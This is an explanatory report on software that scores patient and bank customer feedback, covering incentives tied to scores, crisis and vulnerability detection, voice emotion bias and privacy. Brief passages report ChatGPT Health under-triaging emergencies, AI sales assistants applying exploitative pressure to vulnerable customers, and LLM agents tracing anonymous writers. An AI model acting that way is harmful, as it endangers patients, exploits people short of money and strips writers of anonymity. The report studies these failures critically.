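The app fault looks 90 times as serious, although the commission may have cost customers £11 million. A perfect classifier would change the last row to 900 and 10, leaving the ratio the same. The bank would have to look for the commission problem in its own records, for example by comparing the interest rates of similar borrowers.

### What people can notice

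People are good witnesses to delay, rudeness, confusing bills and faulty apps because they experience these directly and need no special knowledge to recognise them. Sehgal and colleagues found 200 topics in Yelp reviews of US health services. The five topics most typical of negative reviews were unfair payment, poor treatment, unhelpful phone calls, time on hold and malpractice. The five most typical of positive reviews were kindness, calming nerves, professionalism, helpful service and staff who did more than people expected. None of these five positive topics was about whether the treatment worked.

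Satisfaction also depends on some of these things much more than others. In *Identifying Patients' Preference During Their Hospital Experience*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 28,054 comments from a large hospital in Shanghai into 22 themes and compared them with the patients' satisfaction scores. Patients who complained about a lack of kindness had 60% lower odds of being highly satisfied, and those who complained about technical competence had 31% lower odds. Complaints about the food and the ward were among the most common but had no significant relation to satisfaction.

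A count of negative comments gives a complaint about lunch the same weight as a complaint about a cruel nurse, so hospitals should at least report the themes separately. The result for technical competence may be weaker because patients often can't judge it. As in the Norwegian studies, the same person wrote the comment and gave the score, so the result shows what satisfaction consists of, not how good the care was.

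| Problem | When the person is likely to notice | What tends to reach the comments |
|---|---|---|
| App crashes during a payment | At once | Many complaints |
| Rude receptionist or long wait | At once | Complaints, some of them polite |
| Wrong tablets on a ward | Sometimes, if the patient knows the usual ones | A few reports, often without emotional words |
| Missed diagnosis | Months or years later | Often thanks at the time |
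| Hidden commission on a loan | Rarely, until someone publicises it | Almost nothing, then a flood |

More specific questions can reveal some problems. O'Hara, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety*, asked 2,471 hospital inpatients in the UK about the safety of their care. Nearly a quarter (579) reported at least one concern, making 1,155 reports in total. A general question about the patient's experience might never have prompted many of these reports. Patients and customers can't report harm they haven't noticed, so hospitals still need case reviews and test results, and banks need checks on prices and sales.

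Scores can also fall because an organisation did the right thing. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold may disappoint the patient. A bank that blocks a payment to a fraudster may get an angry message from the customer it protected, and the software will correctly label that message negative.

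## What happens when organisations act on the scores?

An imperfect score can still be useful if it leads staff to a real problem they can fix. Complaints about waiting, bills and noise work well for this. Problems tend to start when money or someone's job depends on the score, because staff then have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

Most research on acting on feedback concerns survey ratings. Few researchers have studied organisations that acted on labels made by software, and findings about survey ratings may not apply to those labels.

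### Changes that followed comment analysis

The fullest published account of a hospital acting on machine labels comes from Alexandra Hospital in Singapore. Shankar and Yip took their results to three workshops with 15 health professionals, eight administrators and five patient representatives, and the hospital then made five changes. It sent text alerts to waiting patients, redesigned its bills, trained staff to give clear information with empathy, reduced noise and improved bedside amenities on some wards, and let patients choose between digital and face-to-face service. A separate team met every two weeks to monitor each change.

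Satisfaction with waiting times rose by 18% and ratings of doctors' communication by 15%. As with the fall in billing complaints, there was no comparison group. The hospital tried the renovations on pilot wards first, which could have allowed a comparison, but Shankar and Yip report only "meaningful improvements" there.

It is also unclear how much the software contributed, since staff at most hospitals already know that patients dislike long waits and confusing bills. It more likely helped by showing that patients under 35 raised 37% more concerns about digital access and efficiency than older patients did, because that difference is hard to spot by reading comments one at a time.

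When people checked the labels on 1,000 comments, they found 78.3% correct overall, but only 67.5% correct for ambiguous comments. That is accurate enough to show that waiting is a common complaint when thousands of comments mention it, but not to judge one ward on a month's comments.

When wards receive few comments, their scores can also appear to improve by chance. Suppose a hospital group has 50 wards, each receives 40 comments a month, and 10% of the comments on every ward are negative in the long run. The average ward has four negative comments a month, but there is an 88% chance that at least one ward will have eight or more in a given month. If managers send a team to the worst ward, its figure will probably fall back towards four the next month, even if the team has no effect. A fairer test would be to pick the ten worst wards, send the team to five chosen at random and compare the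 two groups.

In English general practice, feedback seems to have changed very little. *Implementation and use of the Friends and Family Test*, a report by the health policy research unit PIRU, draws on interviews in late 2015 with 134 people, mostly clinicians, managers and patient representatives at 42 practices. The practices found the test easy to run but rarely did more than their contracts required. Staff distrusted the ratings because few patients answered and those who did were self-selected. They found the comments too vague to identify what had gone wrong, and usually couldn't ask for details because the comments were anonymous. Praise lifted morale, but PIRU judged the overall effect on quality improvement negligible.

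Software would not have solved those problems, since a practice with a few vague comments can read them all. It is more useful to a hospital group that receives 10,000 comments, but no NHS trust seems to have published a controlled test of whether patients' experience improved after it started using software to label comments.

### How a skewed signal steers money and effort

People who comment can attract money away from people who don't, and the result can change who comments next. Imagine two clinics of the same size, each with 200 unhappy patients. Clinic A's patients are more used to complaining. The hospital divides £300,000 a year between the clinics in proportion to their negative comments, and every £10,000 solves the problems of five unhappy patients. By the second year, clinic A's patients have learned that commenting works, while clinic B's have seen less change and have mostly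 given up:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy patients, first year | 200 | 200 |
| Share of them who comment | 20% | 10% |
| Negative comments | 40 | 20 |
| Money received | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| Unhappy patients, second year | 100 | 150 |
| Share of them who comment | 30% | 4% |
| Negative comments | 30 | 6 |
| Money received | £250,000 | £50,000 |

In the second year, clinic B has more unhappy patients than clinic A but receives a sixth of the money. Clinic B's chart looks excellent because negative comments have fallen by 70%, but the number of unhappy patients has fallen by only 25%. The chart would look the same even if the classifier made no errors.

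The commenting rates in this example are invented. There is little direct evidence that an organisation's response changes who comments, though some banking evidence fits the idea. In the FCA's survey, many customers with a problem kept quiet because they expected nothing to happen. Credit repair firms, by contrast, had a reason to send more disputes each time a credit bureau deleted an entry.

Staff may also shift their effort towards what the score covers. In the impact statement for its 10-year NHS plan, the UK government warns that organisations may concentrate on what they measure while other parts of their work get worse. A score based on comments covers mainly what patients notice. A nurse with ten spare minutes could answer call bells sooner or double-check the drug charts. Answering the bells is good care and brings thanks, but patients never see the second check, so a ward under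 pressure to raise its score might drop that check.

### Pain questions and opioids

The best-studied case of doctors allegedly working to a score comes from HCAHPS, the US hospital survey, which used to include three items about pain. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' charity, two of them asked how often the patient's pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has published hospitals' pain scores since 2008. In 2012 it began using them in a programme that raises or lowers hospitals' payments according to their performance.

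Many doctors thought this rewarded them for prescribing opioids, a class of strong and potentially addictive painkillers. A patient who was refused a stronger drug might rate the hospital poorly. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* reports that in April 2016 the campaign group Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing asked CMS to drop the questions, arguing that hospitals had a financial incentive to score well. Clinicians gave similar accounts in *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*. One hospital doctor believed that a hospital would not get paid unless its patients' pain was well controlled. The clinicians also blamed a report that promoted checking pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside temperature and pulse. It came out in 2000, more than a decade before the payments began.

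The doctor greatly overestimated the money at stake. In a question-and-answer session that the Quality Reporting Center (2016) transcribed, Medicare officials called the effect of the pain questions on a hospital's overall payment negligible. The arithmetic supports them. For the 2017 payment year, Medicare held back 2% of hospitals' basic payments for inpatient stays and shared the money out by performance. The survey counted for a quarter of the performance score, and pain for about a tenth of the survey's part:

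0.02 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

If a hospital received $100 million, about $50,000 of it would have depended directly on its score for pain, or perhaps twice that, because good performers could earn back more than Medicare had held back. But managers can press staff hard over a small sum, and doctors act on what they believe and on what their managers tell them.

Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) found some support for the doctors' concern. They examined 623,957 hospital stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. About 15% of the stays led to a new opioid prescription within a week of discharge. The rate was slightly higher at hospitals where more patients said their pain was always well managed. A hospital three quarters of the way up the ranking of pain scores had a rate 0.89 percentage points higher than one a quarter of the way up, or about nine more stays in every 1,000.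 Some of these prescriptions led to long-term use. Of 77,092 stays with a new prescription, 42.5% were followed by another opioid claim more than 90 days after discharge.

*Postoperative opioid prescribing and the pain scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment* (2017), a summary from AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare research, covers a study by Lee, Hu, Brummett and colleagues that found no relationship between opioid prescribing after surgery and hospitals' pain scores. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they used insurance claims for 31,481 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals and sorted the hospitals into five groups by the amount of opioids that patients received in the month after discharge. Most patients in every group said their pain was well managed.

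Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* that patients' satisfaction scores did not change when a New York hospital system cut its opioid prescriptions after one type of hip surgery. The study compared 88 patients from before the change with only 25 from after it, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

All three studies tested whether more prescribing goes with better scores. None tested the doctors' allegation that payment caused more prescribing. Jena's and Lee's teams counted prescriptions after discharge, whereas the survey asked about pain during the stay. A hospital could have given patients many opioids on the ward and few to take home, or the reverse.

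An evaluation of the payment programme bears more directly on the allegation. Its abstract is reproduced in *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The researchers matched similar groups and compared how their scores changed after payments began, which removes changes that affected both groups alike. The payments seem to have improved only one survey measure, pain management, which was the one that worried doctors. The scores can't show how hospitals raised it, though. Doctors may have prescribed more opioids, or nurses may have asked about pain more often and used other treatments.

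Opioid prescribing in the US peaked in 2012, the year pain scores began to affect payments, and fell while the scores counted. The payments therefore can't have started the rise in prescribing, although they may have slowed the fall.

CMS (2016) removed pain from the payment formula anyway. It said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" but wanted to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians might feel. It also rewrote the questions to ask whether staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. Staff could do well on these without prescribing anything. CMS (2018) then dropped the new questions too, on the advice of a presidential commission on the opioid crisis and to comply with a new law, leaving the survey with 29 questions for patients discharged from October 2019.

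Taking pain out of the payment formula is easier to defend than removing the pain questions. The first change ended the direct incentive while hospitals could still learn whether patients were in pain. After CMS removed the questions, patients whose pain staff had ignored could report it only in a comment box, if the hospital offered one. According to the blog's abstract, the payment programme may also become less effective at improving satisfaction without its one successful measure.

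No software judged any of these answers. If a hospital paid its wards according to the sentiment of patients' comments, it would create the same temptation and add labelling errors. Even a ward with no unhappy patients could lose money if the software mislabelled comments as negative.

### Patient Power Payments

Under the government's 10-year plan for the NHS in England, published in July 2025, the NHS would contact patients after their care and ask whether the provider should receive the full payment (Pye, 2026, *‘Like paying 80% for a meal’*). Any money that patients withheld would go to regional improvement funds.

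The government has since narrowed the first trial to some gynaecology services, and the withheld money will pay for improvements to those services. Picker expects the pilot to run during 2026/27, with recommendations to follow in the 2028/29 NHS Payment Scheme, due in early 2028. HSJ's *NHSE launches programme to enable ‘patient power payments’* reports that work has begun on a national feedback system to support the payments.

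There is a reasonable case for the idea. A patient's bad experience usually costs the hospital nothing, and the interviews in general practice suggest that feedback without consequences changes little. The UK government argues that the payments could give hospitals a reason to prioritise patients' experience and help patients feel that the NHS listens to them.

Other NHS payments have changed care. The government cites research on a scheme that pays hospitals extra for following good practice with hip fractures. After it began, the share of patients operated on promptly rose by about 15 percentage points, hospital stays shortened by 2.7 days, and deaths within a year, which had been rising, fell. That scheme rewards specific actions that hospital staff control. A patient's decision to withhold money is harder to learn from, because staff may not know what they did wrong. Picker's review of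 research on payment for quality recommends tying payments closely to what doctors can change, and found the evidence on schemes that use patients' reports limited and inconsistent.

The government's impact statement also warns of "perverse incentives to improve the most ‘visible’ aspects of care". It adds that when a patient withholds payment, the provider will already have spent the money on treatment, and that the worst services could lose the most unless the regional funds support them. The gynaecology pilot partly deals with this last problem by returning the money to the same service, but the service then has less to lose from a bad experience, which weakens the incentive to improve.

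Picker questions whether patients will know which service they are judging. A woman who waited months because her GP was slow to refer her might withhold money from the gynaecology clinic that treated her well. Patients' views about money may also differ from their views about care. Some may like the idea of paying into an improvement fund even after good treatment, and others may refuse to take money from a struggling clinic even after bad treatment. In a later article, Picker cites the 2026 GP Patient Survey, which found that only 31% of patients referred for specialist care had a choice of provider. Patients who resented having no choice could punish a hospital that had no part in the decision.

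*Patient power payments risk driving defensive medicine in the NHS* (Holden, 2026) reports a survey by the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland, which defends doctors against complaints and claims. Of the doctors in England who answered, 57% said payments based on patient satisfaction would make them more likely to practise defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky procedures, and nearly four in ten said they would consider reducing their NHS work. Of all respondents, 71% called satisfaction too subjective a basis for payment, and 73% warned that the policy could take money from where it is most needed.

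These predictions come from doctors, whom patients would be judging, and doctors may not act as they expect to. But managers have doubts too. In *A financial framework to drive the 10-Year Health Plan*, Cook writes for the NHS Alliance that NHS leaders support a closer focus on patients' experience but are sceptical that the current proposals can work, because so many influences on experience are outside a provider's control.

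Much will depend on what happens to the money when a patient doesn't reply. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year, 200 of them are unhappy, and each patient decides whether the clinic receives £50. Four in ten of both the happy and the unhappy patients reply, and every unhappy patient who replies withholds the money.

| If a patient doesn't reply | Payments lost | Cost to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
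| The clinic keeps the money | 80 | £4,000 |
| The clinic loses the money | 680 | £34,000 |

Under the second rule, most of the money clinics lost would be lost because patients didn't reply. Among clinics giving the same quality of care, those with many patients who are frail or read little English would lose the most. Under the first rule, a clinic could save money by discouraging unhappy patients from replying.

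The patient decides on the payment under this scheme, so labelling errors would not affect it. They would matter if a clinic used software to work out from patients' comments why hundreds of payments had been withheld.

### Customer scores in banks

Banks began tying staff pay to customer scores partly because pay based on sales had encouraged staff to sell people things they didn't need. In 2012 Barclays said it would stop paying its UK branch staff for sales and base their bonuses on customer service. Wells Fargo made a similar change in January 2017, after the scandal over its unauthorised accounts.

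A service score is a safer target than a sales count, because staff have no reason to open false accounts to raise it. But it can still distort how they spend their time. Suppose 50 of a branch's customers answer the Net Promoter question. Twenty give 9 or 10, fifteen give 7 or 8, and fifteen give 6 or less, so the branch scores 40 − 30 = 10. If staff persuade five customers who would have given 8 to give 9, the score doubles to 20. If they spend the same time solving one customer's serious problem, and that customer's rating rises from 0 to 6, the score stays at 10. An employee whose bonus depended on the score would do better to concentrate on customers who were already fairly content.

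Fred Reichheld, who introduced the Net Promoter Score, has criticised companies for tying it to the pay of front-line staff, because staff then care more about the score than about serving customers. His criticism is of companies in general, and there is little public evidence on how often bank staff plead for high marks or choose whom to survey.

There is even less evidence on products and branches. Banks announce new apps and branch closures without publishing the customer scores behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores made a difference. When banks do publish results, they tend to report their own savings. NatWest, for example, says it saved staff hours, but that doesn't show whether customers who complained got better answers.

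If software scored every recorded call, staff could no longer game the results by influencing which customers answered a survey. But they could make a call sound better by ending it warmly without solving the problem, or by leaving a colleague to give the bad news. An adviser who often has to refuse loans would also tend to score worse than one who can approve every request.

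## What can go wrong when one person's words are scored?

A model can be accurate enough to count the customers who are in trouble but not to find them. Suppose 10,000 people phone a bank in a month, and 100 of them are in serious difficulty, perhaps because they can't afford food or because a relative is taking their money. The bank's software has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9:

| | In serious difficulty | Not in serious difficulty | All callers |
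|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

The software flags 1,070 of 10,000 callers, or 10.7%, as in difficulty. The correction for totals turns this into (0.107 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 1%, which is exactly right. But a manager who wants to help these callers still has a list of 1,070 names. Only 80 of them are in difficulty, and the list omits another 20 callers who are.

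The list is mostly wrong because the callers who are not in difficulty vastly outnumber those who are, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. With sensitivity still at 0.8, precision (the share of flagged callers who are in difficulty) depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms | Callers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 990 | 1,070 | 7% |
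| 0.99 | 99 | 179 | 45% |
| 0.997 | 30 | 110 | 73% |

Models that predict suicide and self-harm have this problem in practice. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, yet precision was only 6% to 17%. They also calculated that one hypothetical model would have a precision of 0.1% for suicide in the general population, and 66% for repeated self-harm among people whom a hospital had just treated for self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year. They concluded that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

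Those models try to predict what someone will do. Recognising that a person has already written about being in danger is an easier task.

### Comments that can't wait

Patients sometimes use a feedback form to report abuse by a member of staff, fear of going home to a violent partner, or thoughts of suicide. If the hospital only sees comments summarised in a monthly chart, staff may not see the disclosure for weeks. A sentiment label is a poor way to detect these disclosures because it describes tone. "Thank you all for your kindness, I won't be needing any more appointments" would probably count as positive, even if the writer was considering suicide.

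Tone carries some information about suicide risk. *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events* (Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues, 2023) compared 420 messages that patients had sent within 30 days of a suicide-related event with 420 other messages. The first group had a lower average sentiment score. But the study used groups of equal size. In a real inbox, messages sent close to a suicide-related event are rare, so nearly all the negative messages come from people who are not about to harm themselves.

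A detector built for the purpose did much better. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes one that a US online mental health provider ran on patients' chat messages. A filter first picked out messages containing any phrase from a list compiled by experts. A classifier then estimated the probability that each of these messages described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, and flagged any above 1%. The team set the threshold this low because missing a crisis is worse than raising a false alarm.

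In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about one in 180 described a crisis. The system caught about 97% of these, and 66% of the messages it flagged were real crises. That share was so high because the system wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of non-crisis messages each day. Specialists typically saw crisis messages after 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before.

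The system missed 17 crisis messages. Four never reached the classifier because the phrase list lacked expressions such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Staff also read the messages that the system did not flag, so a miss delayed the reply but did not prevent it. Some of the researchers worked for the provider, and the study did not measure whether faster replies prevented harm.

A hospital could run a similar detector on survey comments, but would have to test it there first. The same system had a specificity of only 12% on an earlier set of messages, many of them from the week before a crisis. Staff would also be unable to contact the writers of anonymous Friends and Family Test comments.

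### Ranking messages by urgency

Some software ranks patient messages so that doctors read the most urgent first. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models two messages at a time and asking which was more urgent. The best model was right 77% of the time on pairs of real messages to a US hospital, with extracts from the patients' records. Random guessing would score 50%, and one model that the team had not trained for the task scored 53%.

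The best model correctly ordered 72% of the pairs that were close in urgency and 92% of those far apart, such as an emergency and a complaint that needs only home care. The 92% is based on only 51 pairs, and the model put the much less urgent message first in about four of them. Privacy rules kept the team from testing the leading commercial models on these messages. The answers used to judge the models also came partly from software, since a language model inferred each message's urgency from the doctor's reply.

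A ranking also creates a risk for patients at the bottom, whose messages may never reach the top if new ones keep being ranked above them. Gatto and colleagues suggest including a message's waiting time in its rank, and note that some health systems require a reply within 72 hours.

Tone can distort these judgements. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked doctors and five models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did. Its accuracy fell ten percentage points when the researchers rewrote the patients' descriptions in more emotional, colloquial language.

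The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the team repeated the comparison using only cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, the doctors' accuracy did not fall. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, by 13 or more for two other models, and by only 1.3 for a model built for medicine. The five models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected by such changes.

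Calm wording can hide an emergency. Soon after OpenAI launched its health advice tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, researchers at the New York hospital group Mount Sinai ran 960 tests on it by varying the circumstances in 60 medical scenarios. The tool recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary in 52% of emergencies, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). When someone in the scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice rose nearly twelvefold.

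Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's tool showed its crisis helpline message more reliably in scenarios with lower suicide risk than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. OpenAI may have fixed this since, and the tool advises patients directly instead of sorting a hospital's messages. But a hospital that uses a language model to sort messages should test it on messages from stoical patients as well as frightened ones.

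### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 the British charity Samaritans, which runs a helpline for people in distress, began scoring people's tweets for suicide risk without asking them. Its free tool, Samaritans Radar, launched on 29 October. When someone signed up, the software searched the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases on a list and emailed the user if it found one. The tool was meant to give people a second chance to notice that a friend was struggling.

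Radar searched the tweets of people who had not signed up and had not been told. According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), the tool was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts the day after its launch. Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems, who used Twitter to support one another. They feared that bullies could sign up and learn when a target was at their lowest, and that people would censor what they wrote. Samaritans suspended the tool after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

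The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, told the charity that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. In its letter, published in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the regulator cited media figures suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. That would mean 24 false alarms for each real one, sent to acquaintances with no training in how to respond. The ICO also pointed out that most of the tool's testers were connected with the project, and that many were keen for it to succeed.

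Radar ran too briefly for anyone to measure whether it saved people or discouraged them from speaking openly. The fear of being watched also applies to hospital feedback. Patients who already fear that criticising staff will affect their care may say even less if a label such as "hostile" could appear next to their name. There is little evidence on how many patients hold back because of that fear.

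Patients can criticise staff freely in anonymous comments, and some will say less if they have to give their names, but nobody can help an anonymous patient who discloses danger. One compromise is to keep the form anonymous, state clearly that staff can't respond to it, and give a phone number for urgent problems. A hospital that collects names can keep the comments and scores out of medical records and away from ward staff.

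### Finding vulnerable bank customers

The FCA expects banks to look for vulnerable customers, meaning those whose circumstances, such as illness, bereavement or low income, make them especially likely to suffer harm. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for all their customers, including vulnerable ones.

Firms can't rely on customers to tell them about a vulnerability. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) found that only four in ten customers with signs of vulnerability had told any financial firm about their situation, and 19% felt that their provider had encouraged them to. The FCA lists using AI to spot possible signs of vulnerability as good practice. *Good job but keep going*, a note on the review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes one firm that analyses speech during calls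 and prompts staff when a customer's words suggest a problem. A joint FCA and ICO statement (2026) describes another firm that calculates a vulnerability score from customers' transactions and chat messages and uses it to adjust the support it offers.

But banks need a narrower target than "vulnerable". The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* reports that 59% of UK adults meet the FCA's definition of vulnerable. Software that flagged every customer would therefore be right more than half the time, but it wouldn't help staff decide whom to call first.

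We mostly don't know whether detecting vulnerable customers leads to better treatment. Most of the firms whose monitoring the FCA examined could not show how they tracked what happened to these customers. In a survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers in UK finance by ArvatoConnect, a vendor, 32% were unsure how to test AI tools on vulnerable customers before using them (CX Today, *Financial services AI rollouts risk leaving vulnerable customers behind, leaders warn*). A third did not know who should be accountable for the results (Jones, 2026, *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*).

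A firm could also use a vulnerability score to sell people things they don't need. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested a detector of exploitative sales pressure in customers' conversations with AI assistants. With assistants built on open-source models, the detector missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative messages to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to similar customers who were not vulnerable. This may be because comforting and exploitative replies to someone short of money both mention their money troubles, and so share many words.

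Ranking callers by anger, as Budapest Bank did before its fine, favours people who show their anger. Suppose 100 of 10,000 callers are in serious difficulty, and 30 of them sound angry, as do 990 of the other callers. If the bank has time to call back 200 of the angry callers, it will reach about six of the people in serious difficulty, compared with two if it chose callers at random. But the other 70 people in difficulty, who may be ashamed, exhausted or polite, have no chance of a call. Customers who learn how the system works would also have a reason to sound angry.

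### Hearing emotion in a voice

Emotion recognition software can judge the words in a transcript, the sound of the voice (including pitch, loudness, speed and pauses), or both. Developers usually train the software on recordings that listeners have labelled, and many of the standard recordings are of actors. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, notes that other people's labels often differ from speakers' own reports of what they felt.

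Real calls sound very different from acted ones. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied calls to eye patients by an automated voice agent made by Ufonia, where most of the researchers work. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long, compared with 13% in a popular set of acted recordings. Two patients answered a similar question with the same words, "Some of the time", but the people labelling the calls heard frustration in only one of them, a difference that a transcript can't show.

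The researchers tested five models on 714 turns from 30 calls. In 39 of those turns, the patient spoke a single word in frustration. Each model detected the frustration in three or four of the 39 when given the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected it in 23 when given the audio and told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, but in four when given a general instruction that did not mention delivery. A newer Gemini model and two small open models were less accurate overall with the audio than with the transcript.

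The best methods scored only about 72% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The team had chosen calls likely to contain frustration, so false alarms would make up a larger share of alerts on ordinary calls, where frustration is rarer.

Quiet emotions are the hardest for software to detect. In *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), the software's ratings of anger had an average correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, but its performance fell sharply for subtle, low-energy states. A system that detects anger better than despair would move quiet callers even further down the list.

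Most of the evidence on accents, age and speech conditions concerns speech recognition, which turns a call into a transcript. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites studies in which it made more mistakes with Scottish English, African American English, and the voices of children and older people. It was also much worse with dysarthria, slurred or weak speech often caused by a stroke or Parkinson's disease. Any software that scores the transcript is then working from text that contains these mistakes. Software that scores the sound of the voice could make other mistakes, because Parkinson's disease can make a contented person's voice quiet and flat.

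One small study found no such gap for emotion. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 to act out emotions in Danish and English, and found no significant difference by age or language. With 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and it did not include spontaneous speech from bank customers.

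In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), a call-centre worker said that the software judged customers by how loudly they spoke and often mistook a normal voice for a bad attitude. Most staff ignored the emotion tags because they could hear the customer's mood for themselves.

Staff can't ignore the tags if managers judge their work by similar scores. Suppose two advisers each take 200 calls a month and handle 20 of them badly. The software catches all the bad calls, but it also wrongly marks down 5% of the first adviser's good calls and 15% of the second's, because the second has a loud voice or an unfamiliar accent. The first adviser appears to have 29 bad calls and the second 47. Scoring more calls would not close the gap, because the software would keep marking down more of the second adviser's good calls.

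### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most common safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. In the crisis detection system, specialists reviewed each flagged message before anyone contacted the patient, and two out of three alerts were real. At the bank in the first example, staff would find about 12 false alarms for each real case, and might soon treat the list the way call-centre staff treated the emotion tags. Human review therefore works best when the software is fairly precise.

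It also matters whether the software adds people to the list or removes them. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* studied a US emergency department that serves American Indian communities. These are the shares of patients who later attempted or died by suicide that each method had identified:

| Who counts as at risk | Share identified |
|---|---|
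| Patients identified by screening | 18% |
| Patients flagged by the model | 78% |
| Patients identified by either method | 80% |
| Patients identified by both methods | 13% |

Flagging only the patients identified by both methods raised precision from 2.2% for screening alone to 5%, but missed almost nine in ten of the people at risk. Flagging patients identified by either method found most of the people at risk, but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the other patients. Those false flags are acceptable if they lead to a conversation, but not if they lead to something the patient may not want, such as a hospital admission.

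The low figure for screening is a reason not to rely only on direct questions, but a question gives people a way to get help that doesn't depend on how upset they sound. A feedback form can ask, "Do you need someone to contact you about your safety?", and a banking app can offer a box for describing personal circumstances, as one firm in the FCA and ICO statement does. In the FCA's research, 58% of customers who had told their provider about their situation said the provider had made changes as a result. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend going further and assessing every patient's needs instead of using a score to choose among them.

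The hardest errors to find are the software's failures to flag people in difficulty. In one example in the FCA and ICO statement, a firm checks at least 20 cases a month involving customers already identified as vulnerable. This can show whether those customers received good support, but it can't find anyone who was overlooked. Random checks of unflagged callers can find these people, but only slowly. In the example at the start of this section, 20 of the 8,930 callers whom the software did not flag are in difficulty. A random sample of 20 unflagged callers would have about a 4% chance of including even one person in difficulty, and a sample of 1,000 would include about two on average.

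Auditors can search more efficiently by reading calls that scored just below the threshold, and by going back to the earlier calls of customers who later missed payments or reported abuse. They can also use mystery shoppers, who pose as customers in difficulty. Money and Mental Health, a charity that does this for banks, found that some banks spotted signs of vulnerability and sent customers to the right team more quickly (Stevens (2026), in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*). However, real customers may reveal much less than mystery shoppers, who know what they are supposed to reveal.

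## What do privacy and AI laws require when feedback is analysed?

Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so an organisation's duties depend first on whether anyone could work out who wrote a comment. Deleting the name is seldom enough to prevent that. The comment "I had twins on Maple Ward on Christmas Day and nobody asked about my lupus" names nobody, but any midwife who worked that shift would know who wrote it.

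Details that identify nobody on their own can identify someone when combined. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, half of them women, spread evenly over 20 wards and 12 months. A comment that reveals its writer's sex, ward and month of stay fits about 21 patients (10,000 × 1/2 × 1/20 × 1/12). If it also mentions an illness that one patient in 100 has, it probably fits only the writer. According to *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), health data in the UK count as anonymous only if at least five people share every combination of details in them. The comment passes that test without the illness but fails it with the illness included. The ICO's guidance also requires organisations to consider what an intruder with a language model could find out.

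### Tracing a writer with a language model

Tracing an anonymous writer used to take a skilled person hours, which protected most people. AI agents that search the web have made it cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and removed names, links and usernames. Their agent identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per person. All these users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

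Interviews are closer to patient feedback. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available tools to link six of 24 interviews to particular published works. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but had no list of the real names to check against.

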